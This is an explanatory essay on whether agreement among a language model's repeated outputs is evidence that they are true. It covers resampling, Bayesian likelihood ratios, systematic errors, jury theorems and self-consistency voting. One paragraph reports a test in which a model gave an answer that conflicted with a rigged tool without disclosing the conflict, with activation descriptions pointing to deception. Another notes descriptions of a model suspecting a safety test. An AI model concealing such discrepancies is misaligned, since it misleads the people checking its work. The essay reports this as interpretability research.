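# Agreement across nearby contexts as evidence that a model-generated explanation is true

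## What it means for a model to agree with itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not always give the same answer to the same question. Researchers therefore ask a model a question several times, or in several slightly different forms, and trust a claim that recurs more than one that appears only once. They use this method to catch invented facts and, more recently, to decide which descriptions of a model's inner workings to believe.

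Suppose someone asks a model ten times who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010, and nine of the ten answers name the same person. The *agreement*, or the share of attempts that produced the same claim, is then 90%. The nine repetitions directly show only that this model tends strongly to give this name when asked this question. That may be because its training text contained the right name many times, or because a wrong name fits the question so well that the model gives it nearly every time.

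Repeating a question sometimes reveals that a model is guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, while the real date is in autumn, so the disagreement showed that it was guessing. Repetition was less helpful when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered only 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so the model gave at least one wrong answer five or more times. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, had Meta's small model Llama3-8B-Instruct count the full stops in the string ".!..!..!" five times, reasoning step by step. It answered 3 four times and 5 once. The string has five full stops, so a majority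 vote would have rejected the only correct answer.

### How repeated answers come to differ

A model writes one *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. A token's place in the text, counted from the start, is its *token position*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities and picks one token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a weighted random choice. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats for the next position. Picking tokens this way is called *sampling*, and a *resample* is another complete output sampled from the same model on the same input.

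*Temperature* sets how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. At temperature $T$, a token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. The model is the same in each case, but its agreement with itself would change with the temperature, so an agreement figure means little unless the temperature is reported too. The method of choosing tokens also matters. When Liang and colleagues had Llama3-8B-Instruct pick a single digit under five different methods, four gave 4 and one gave 3. The same model thus reached 80% agreement on two different wrong answers to the full-stop question.

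Small differences can also grow. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, points out that an early divergence can compound over that long text.

Runs can differ even at a temperature of 0, where the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs on about a quarter of exact repeats at temperature 0, and llama3.1-8b on less than a tenth. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add (with three digits of precision, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250), so a different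 order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

Outside researchers are losing control over temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* still includes the instruction to leave the setting out. Anyone can resample these models, but only at the level of randomness Anthropic has chosen.

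### What goes on between question and answer

Some of the claims at issue describe the inside of a model. A model turns text into scores by passing it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds an *activation*, a list of numbers that represents its internal state at that point. A person can learn almost nothing by looking at these numbers.

Researchers can read a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property. To build a probe for truth, they record activations while the model reads statements whose truth they already know, fit the classifier to those examples, and then apply it to new statements. The probe detects how the model represents a statement, which can change even when the facts don't. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the "factuality" readings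 for true and false answers swapped during a conversation about consciousness.

Another tool is a second language model that describes an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one example, the natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in the details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". A fluent, specific claim that a model produces without support is called a *confabulation*.

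*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Confidence can be a number the model states, or how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested both measures on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer in every model they tested, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, accuracy roughly matched that frequency.

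A badly calibrated estimate can still help distinguish better claims from worse ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, about 10%. Yet when one settled and one unsettled conjecture were picked at random, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Agreement may also help distinguish better claims from worse ones, even where claims with 90% agreement are right much less than 90% of the time.

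### Three ways to vary the context

Researchers test a claim for agreement across *nearby contexts*, small variations of the original situation that should not change whether the claim is true. They get these contexts in three ways, all without changing the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine every computation it performs.

| Variation | What changes | What stays the same |
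|---|---|---|
| Resampling one input | The random draws | Weights, training data, the whole prompt |
| Changing the input slightly | Wording, order or format of the prompt; usually the random draws too | Weights, training data, the substance of the question |
| Moving to an adjacent token position | The activation under study; the random draws behind its description | Weights, training data, the prompt and nearly all the earlier text |

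Resampling changes the least. The draws are close to independent, but they all come from the same probability distribution, set by the weights and the prompt. More draws measure that distribution more precisely. Nine matching answers out of ten are compatible with a long-run share from about 60% to 98%. A thousand draws would estimate the share to within about two points, but they would add no evidence about who won the award. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in their definitions in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that a model can agree with itself completely and be wrong on every sample.

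Changing the input can expose errors that resampling leaves hidden. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists reasons a model may repeat a wrong answer, including a misconception and a preference for options in a certain position on a multiple-choice list. If a model favours option C because of its position, a hundred resamples will all have that bias, but shuffling the options will reveal it. A misconception would persist after shuffling because it comes from the weights.

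For descriptions of activations, a nearby context can be an adjacent token position. The model computes each activation from the token at that position and the tokens before it, so neighbouring activations depend on almost the same text. In a passage of 500 tokens, for example, the activations at positions 491 and 500 both depend on the first 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of a text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. However, the same model wrote all ten descriptions, so errors it tends to make recur along with its correct claims.

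A *systematic error* is a false claim that recurs because the contexts share its cause. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of systems that label legal documents, gives some idea of how common these errors can be. Two of the systems, Jev and Astra, each repeated the same label across conditions on 28 of 30 items, but five of Jev's repeated labels and six of Astra's were wrong. How much nine repetitions should raise our confidence therefore depends on how often a false answer would also be repeated nine times.

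### Four kinds of claim

It also matters what the claim is about, because that decides whether anyone can check it.

Answers about the world are the easy case. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer with a link to a supporting web page, and a second person answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. They estimate that about 3% of the questions still have problems. This procedure also relies on agreement, but both people looked the answer up, whereas a resampled answer comes from the same weights as the first.

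A model's judgments of other outputs, such as whether an answer is right or which of two essays is better, are harder to check. The usual method is to compare them with people's judgments. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to mark the answers in SimpleQA, checked 300 of its marks by hand and disagreed with two, but ChatGPT had been given the correct answers. People often disagree about which of two essays is better, and then there is no firm standard for checking the model's choice.

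Explanations of a model's internal state are only partly checkable. Anyone can read a passage to check the claim that it mentions a Korean king. A claim that the model suspects it is in a safety test can't be checked directly because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They instead made test scenarios more realistic and found that descriptions of this suspicion became rarer.

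A model's answers can also include reports about itself. Its estimates about conjectures are one example, and a researcher could check them by letting the model try. If a model reports that it chose an answer because of a certain paragraph, a researcher can delete the paragraph and ask again. There is no agreed test for a model's report that it finds a task unpleasant.

Agreement matters most for claims about beliefs and inner states, where there may be little other evidence, and least for the award question, which a search can settle. But measuring how well agreement predicts truth requires cases where the truth is already known, so researchers usually measure it on checkable claims and apply the result to the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their finding on recurrence covers only claims about the input text, and that they let it guide how they read claims about the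 model's thinking. That may be reasonable, but it assumes that a describing model goes wrong about beliefs in much the same way as it goes wrong about Korean books, and their data on the input text cannot test that assumption.

### The truth has to hold still

Agreement can only count as evidence if the claim is either true in all the contexts compared or false in all of them. Wei and colleagues included this requirement in the rules for SimpleQA. They excluded questions like "who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy", because new seasons can change the answer, but accepted the same question about Season 13. Two conflicting answers about Season 13 must include at least one mistake, but if the question doesn't name a season, both may be right for different years, so the conflict isn't evidence that either is wrong.

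Comparing explanations across token positions can mislead, since a model's internal state is supposed to change as it reads and writes. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception at the token where it gave that answer, but not at the tokens leading up to it. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to deceive. If a claim appears at one token and nowhere nearby, counting repetitions cannot show whether it is a confabulation or an accurate description of something that happened only there.

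## How much agreement raises the probability that a claim is true

Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for working out how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, because it is four times as likely to be true as false. In terms of odds, the theorem is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

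A claim's recurrence in a nearby context multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the recurrence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If true claims recur in 90% of contexts and false ones in 30%, one recurrence triples the odds. If both recur in 90% of contexts, the ratio is 1, and a recurrence leaves the odds unchanged.

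The odds before the evidence come from the *base rate*, the share of claims of this kind that are true. In the calculations below, the base rate covers only claims that a model has already made once. Someone then checks whether the model makes the claim again in each context.

### A formula that allows for systematic errors

Suppose that a true claim recurs in each context with probability $t$, independently of the other contexts. A share $s$ of false claims are systematic errors, which recur every time. The other false claims are accidents, and each recurs in any given context with probability $f$, again independently. A true claim then recurs in all of $n$ contexts with probability $t^n$, and a false one with probability $s + (1-s)f^n$. The likelihood ratio for $n$ recurrences out of $n$ is

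$$\frac{t^n}{s + (1-s)f^n}$$

The first column of ratios below uses $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. Each of the other two columns changes one of those numbers.

| Contexts, all in agreement | Ratio | If no errors are systematic ($s = 0$) | If true claims always recur ($t = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 91 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.4 million | 10.0 |

Without systematic errors, ten recurrences would settle whether almost any claim is true. If one false claim in ten is systematic, ten recurrences are weaker evidence than three. Only 0.8% of accidental errors recur three times in a row, so about 93% of the false claims that survive three contexts are systematic, and further contexts cannot remove them.

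If true claims always recur, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is at least $s$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/s$, which is 10 in this example. Stronger evidence requires contexts in which fewer errors are systematic. Halving $s$ doubles the limit, while increasing the number of contexts from ten to a thousand barely changes the ratio.

The probability that a recurring claim is true also depends on the base rate. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, about 73 of the true claims and about 96 of the 900 false ones will recur in all three contexts. A claim that recurs in all three therefore has only a 43% chance of being true. If half the claims were true to begin with, that chance would be 87%.

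Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If someone checks a single context and the claim does not recur there, the odds that it is true fall by a factor of 7.2, because 72% of false claims fail such a check and only 10% of true ones do. That failure is slightly stronger evidence against the claim than three recurrences out of three would be for it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the extreme case in his *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone tries to check a remembered train time by picturing the page of the timetable, but the picture comes from the same memory. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises the objection that justification has to appeal to something independent, and that consulting the imagined timetable is like buying several copies of one newspaper to confirm a headline. In the formula, the newspaper has $s = 1$ and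 $t = 1$, since every copy carries the headline whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 for any number of copies. The first copy may still be good evidence if the newspaper is usually right, but that belongs in the base rate. A second copy could reveal a smudged digit in the first, and resampling a model can similarly expose an accident of one draw.

### Jurors who have heard the same witnesses

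In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. With 101 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Real juries do not approach certainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes to common causes. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but they have all heard the same testimony, so a witness who lies convincingly can mislead them all.

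*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) modifies Condorcet's theorem. In Condorcet's version, the facts of the case influence each vote directly. In the modified version, the facts produce a shared body of evidence, and that evidence influences the votes. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and watches ten jurors vote to acquit. The outsider should expect the eleventh to acquit as well, since the ten votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, those ten votes would not help the outsider predict the eleventh.

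More jurors do cancel out individual misreadings of the evidence. Dietrich and List proved that a very large jury almost certainly votes as an ideal observer of the same evidence would, which means that it is wrong whenever the evidence would mislead that observer. The likelihood ratio for a unanimous guilty verdict therefore has a ceiling:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence points to guilt} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{evidence points to guilt} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

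If those probabilities are 95% and 5%, the ceiling is 19. With jurors who each read the evidence correctly 70% of the time, the ratio is 2.1 for one juror, 15 for five who agree and 18.9 for ten. From even odds, a ratio of 19 gives a 95% probability of guilt. A court that required more than 95% could then never convict on the votes alone, however many jurors agreed.

Resamples of a language model share the same weights and prompt, as jurors share the same evidence. If the weights and prompt together favour a wrong answer, no number of resamples will correct it.

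Condorcet's theorem does not guarantee that a majority of resamples is probably right, even if the resamples are independent. The theorem also requires competence, meaning that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems presents a tension between these two conditions. Votes are independent only once everything that the voters share is held fixed, including any misleading evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. Resamples on a single question are independent in the same sense. If a model usually gets a question wrong in the same way, as Llama3-8B-Instruct may with the full stops, a larger sample would only make a wrong majority more likely.

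### When unanimity is suspicious

In the first column of ratios above, the evidence gets weaker after three contexts. By the 22nd consecutive recurrence the ratio is below 1, so perfect agreement would count against the claim. This is right in some situations, although it sounds like a mistake in the formula.

Under ancient Jewish law, a defendant whom all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned to death went free. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) use police line-ups to argue that this rule has a sound statistical basis. In experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and the researchers estimate that witnesses pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks nothing like the others, and that witnesses at these line-ups choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless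 of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The probability of guilt falls because honest witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person. In a fair line-up with a guilty suspect, 23 witnesses (the number of judges who heard an ordinary capital case) would all choose that suspect about three times in ten million. In a biased one, they would do so about 9% of the time. Even though biased line-ups are rare, 23 matching identifications almost certainly came from one, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. The probability therefore returns to its starting value of roughly 50%. Actual judges talk to each other, and Gunn and colleagues do not expect their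 curves to fit the Sanhedrin exactly.

They found the same structure in a test for prime numbers that cryptographic software repeats many times. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4, so $k$ rounds should reduce the risk to at most $4^{-k}$. But a stray memory fault could alter the program so that it accepts everything. If the probability of such a fault is $p$, the risk is $4^{-k}(1-p) + p$, which is the denominator of the fraction above with $f = 1/4$ and $s = p$. For a program that stays in memory for a month, they estimate $p$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the risk the cryptographers were aiming for, and extra rounds do not reduce $p$.

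Whether unanimous agreement is a cause for concern depends on whether true claims or systematic errors recur more consistently across contexts. In the formula, systematic errors recur in every context. In the next table, they recur with probability $g$ in each context, and the other numbers are unchanged. The table compares claims that recur in nine of ten contexts with claims that recur in all ten.

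| How often a systematic error recurs ($g$) | Ratio for 9 out of 10 | Ratio for 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 105,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The figure of 105,000 is unrealistic. It comes from assuming that a systematic error produces agreement in every context, so that a single disagreement rules it out. Real systematic errors sometimes fail to produce agreement. If they fail one time in twenty, the advantage of nine agreements out of ten over ten out of ten shrinks to a factor of about two. If they fail as often as true claims do, the advantage disappears, and both results reach the ceiling of $1/s$. Dietrich and List's juries fit this last case, because their jurors follow misleading evidence as consistently as good evidence. Adding jurors to a unanimous jury then always strengthens the evidence, but by less each time.

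The fall also assumes that true claims are missed independently in each context. That is unlikely for facts a model has learned well, which it will state nearly every time. Suppose that 60% of true claims always recur and the rest recur with probability 0.75, so that the average is still 0.9. The ratio then peaks at about 7.2 and levels off at 6 as more contexts are added. The SimpleQA results are also evidence against a fall, since accuracy there rose with agreement.

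For ordinary factual questions, perfect agreement is probably not a bad sign. There is more reason for suspicion when correct details are known to appear in only some of the descriptions of neighbouring activations. A claim that appears in all of them may then be one that the describing model tends to produce regardless of the activation.

### Agreement cannot create credibility

Agreement between weak sources can be strong evidence, as the philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reproduces his example, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but there are so many false stories a witness could tell that several witnesses telling the same one would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis compared it to drawing the one white marble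 from a huge lot several times in a row.

His argument depends on many wrong answers being possible, all about equally likely. If a model guessing someone's birthday picked each of 365 dates equally often, $f$ would be 1/365. With $t = 0.9$ and no systematic errors, one repetition would multiply the odds that the date is right by about 330. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random repeats its answer half the time, so one repetition multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Many questions fall between these cases because models give some wrong answers more often than others, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

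Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility for agreement to count. But in 1985 Laurence BonJour, defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, held that agreement among independent witnesses would count even if no single report deserved any trust.

Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let $A$ be the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ two reports of it. To say that a report has no credibility is to say that it leaves the probability of $A$ where it was, and this can only be so if the report is equally likely whether $A$ is true or false. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the reports are independent once the truth of $A$ is fixed, their ratios multiply:

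$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } A)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } A)} = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

A hundred reports from witnesses who guess blindly would also give a ratio of 1, because such witnesses agree on a given story as often when it is false as when it is true.

William Roche defends BonJour by reading him as requiring only that a single report leave the claim no more likely true than false, which is a much weaker condition. If a claim starts at 1% and one report raises it to 50%, that report has a likelihood ratio of 99, and a second one like it would raise the claim to 99%. Roche's reading saves BonJour from the proof, but only because each report is already highly informative on its own.

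Huemer himself came to doubt the proof, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he objects to the standard definition of independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism, his alternative requires that, given the first witness's report, a matching second report be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio above 1, which means that credibility is now assumed for the second witness.

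The requirement that a model have some credibility is easy to meet for most factual questions, since the model only has to do better than chance on similar ones. Credibility is harder to establish for claims that nobody can check, such as a model's descriptions of hidden beliefs. If those descriptions had no connection with the beliefs, ten matching descriptions would be no better evidence than one.

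Even when sources are credible and independent, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can always rank the more probable set higher, because the ranking by probability can reverse as the sources become more reliable. Olsson proved a related result for two witnesses who make the same claim. A reversal can happen, for example, when all options are equally likely to be correct and each witness either knows the answer, with some probability, or picks an option at random.

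| Chance that each witness knows the answer | Probability that a shared answer is right, 2 options | Probability that a shared answer is right, 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Agreement on one option out of a hundred is more striking than agreement on one out of two, and it is also better evidence of the right answer if the witnesses are reliable. If they are very unreliable, the shared answer remains improbable because it was so improbable to start with. A reader can therefore give far too much weight to a very specific claim that a model repeats if the model rarely gets such details right.

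### Contexts chosen because they agree

The formula assumes that someone chose the contexts before seeing the answers. Suppose instead that a researcher tries up to twenty rewordings of a question, stops once the original answer has come back three times, and reports only those three. Among the false claims that are accidents, about 79% would recur at least three times in twenty attempts, compared with 0.8% that would recur in all of three contexts chosen in advance. With the numbers used earlier, the selectively reported agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 6.8 for agreement in three contexts chosen in advance. The researcher could avoid the problem by reporting every attempt.

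Sampling settings can weaken the evidence in a similar way, even when no answers are discarded. Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat both true and false claims more consistently, so the higher agreement may be no better evidence that a claim is true.

Reading hundreds of descriptions and picking out the claims that recur does not distort the likelihood ratio, provided the contexts were fixed beforehand. The risk is forgetting the base rate. If only one in ten of the claims searched was true, a claim that recurs in three contexts out of three is still slightly more likely to be false than true, as in the example of the 1,000 claims.

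### What fifty votes are worth

The argument from agreement requires that errors differ, and resampling one model weakens this premise more than any other. The effect is usually measured by estimating how many independent votes would be as informative as the votes collected.

Write 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Let each vote have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two votes. The variance of the average of $n$ votes is then

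$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent votes it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Fifty votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 50/25.5, or about two, independent votes. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is two here, so a million votes would hardly improve on fifty. Survey statisticians have long used the formula for samples in which people from the same village or household tend to answer alike. Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly concluded in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of sources with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

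The software draws each resample separately, so the draws on any one question are independent. Across a set of questions, however, the correctness of one answer is correlated with the correctness of another answer to the same question, because a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Someone who sees one wrong answer learns that the question is probably hard, and should expect the next answer to it to be wrong too.

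Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, had three small open models solve problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, 32 times each at a temperature of 0.7. The 32 solutions were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 for Mistral-7B. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority of Qwen's 32 solutions would have been right on practically every problem, but the majority was right on 82% of them.

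The correlation among items with the same true answer is more relevant to Bayes's theorem, because the likelihood ratio also treats true and false claims separately. Seven open models judged whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) calculates the correlation separately for the answers that people had marked as correct and as incorrect. In the subset with equal numbers of each, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the standard version of the test, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number for the most correlated model from 1.116 to 1.123. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

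Asking different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families amounted to only about two effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges, and found that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. These panels still did better than the repeated judgments of any single model in Zhang and Martinez's balanced data, though the tasks differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

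Even the effective number can be too high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* applies it to unanimous verdicts as well, and counts ten matching votes as 3.51 independent judges. But the formula describes how much an average varies, and systematic errors do the most harm when the result is unanimous. With $f = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, the correlation between contexts among false claims is about 0.29, so ten contexts count as 2.8 independent ones. One recurrence has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, so 2.8 independent recurrences would have a ratio of $3.2^{2.8}$, or about 26. The correct ratio for ten out of ten is 3.5. Measuring how strongly unanimity supports a claim requires counting how often false claims recur in every context, as some experiments on reworded questions have done.

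## Sampling the same question many times

Self-consistency decoding is the usual way to combine repeated answers into one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled several solutions, discarded the reasoning and kept the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The method returns the most common one:

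$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than incorrect ones. There are usually several ways to reach the right answer to a problem, while mistakes at different steps tend to lead to different wrong answers. In their example, two of three sampled solutions reach the right answer, $18 from selling nine eggs at $2 each, and the third makes a mistake. This is Lewis's argument about witnesses applied to arithmetic, and it also depends on errors differing from one another.

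On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution at temperature 0 and 74.4% with 40 samples per question. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it improved only from 79.0% to 80.7%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution's vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution. After they adjusted for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement among solutions was therefore a better sign of correctness than the probability of any one solution.

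The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning, as in a measure called semantic entropy.

### What voting adds for newer models

Voting helps newer models less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off after a few samples and that accuracy sometimes falls when there are many samples.

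*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with models that do not. With one sample, the reasoning models were about 95% to 96% accurate and the others 84% to 90%. Voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. This removed roughly a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less mostly because they had fewer errors to begin with.

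Reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems that a vote could decide. Voting worked less well on the ones that remained because the wrong answers coincided more often. The study also tested whether weighting the vote with six kinds of signal would improve it. The weighted vote gave the same answer as a plain majority in 98.5% of cases, and where the two differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time.

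### More samples settle on the most probable answer

The weights and the prompt fix the probability of every answer, so with enough samples the most common answer is almost certain to be the most probable one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to derive a ceiling for voting. With unlimited samples, voting accuracy on a benchmark equals the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

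Suppose the right answer to one question gets 40% of a model's samples, one wrong answer gets 35%, and the other 25% are scattered among many other answers. On a second question, the 40% and 35% are swapped. The table shows how often the vote would be right, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Right answer has 40%, rival 35% | Right answer has 35%, rival 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
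| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 40 | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |

On the first question, voting finds the correct answer even though most samples are wrong, because the wrong samples are split among different answers. Doing so reliably takes hundreds of samples, since the correct answer leads by only five points. On the second question, accuracy rises at first, because even a small vote eliminates the scattered answers, and then falls towards zero as more samples make the rival's lead clear. Someone who compared only one sample with ten would conclude that voting helps on both questions.

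Nothing in the samples distinguishes the two questions. In both, the leading answer has 40% and the runner-up 35%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines backfire as a 64-sample vote that is less accurate than a single sample. The second question just meets that definition, with 32% accuracy for the vote and 35% for a single sample. In the study, voting backfired on most of the hard science problems given to small models. The study also found that agreement among a few samples could not identify the questions worth voting on.

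One response is to overrule the majority, for example by having the model reason further or write a program to check the result. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts rescues, where the change corrects a wrong answer, and regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A rule that overturned every vote as close as 40 to 35 would produce a rescue on the second question above and a regression on the first. When the study used programs to overrule majorities on competition mathematics, different agreement thresholds produced similar gains in accuracy but different numbers of regressions. A user who wants to avoid losing correct answers would need both counts.

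### When agreement equals accuracy

If a model's majority answers are calibrated, a user can read the share of samples that give the majority answer as the probability that it is right. A stronger form of calibration, which covers every answer the model might give, lets the user estimate the model's error rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

Take all the yes-or-no questions to which a model answers "yes" in a share $q$ of its samples. If the samples are calibrated, "yes" is correct for a share $q$ of those questions. Two samples on the same question disagree if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, so

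$$P(\text{disagree}) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

A single sample is wrong if the truth is "yes" and the sample is "no", or the reverse. The truth is "yes" with probability $q$, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

When $q = 0.8$, the chance that two sampled answers from a calibrated model differ and the chance that one sampled answer is wrong are both 32%. The two chances are equal for every value of $q$, so they are also equal on average over a set of questions.

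Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved the general result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, after noticing the pattern in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures from different random starting weights. In one set of experiments, the networks mislabelled 33.7% of new pictures on average and disagreed with each other on 30.7%. The two rates are surprisingly close, since networks with this error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to about 67% of the pictures. The proof also covers two samples from one calibrated network, as when someone resamples a language model.

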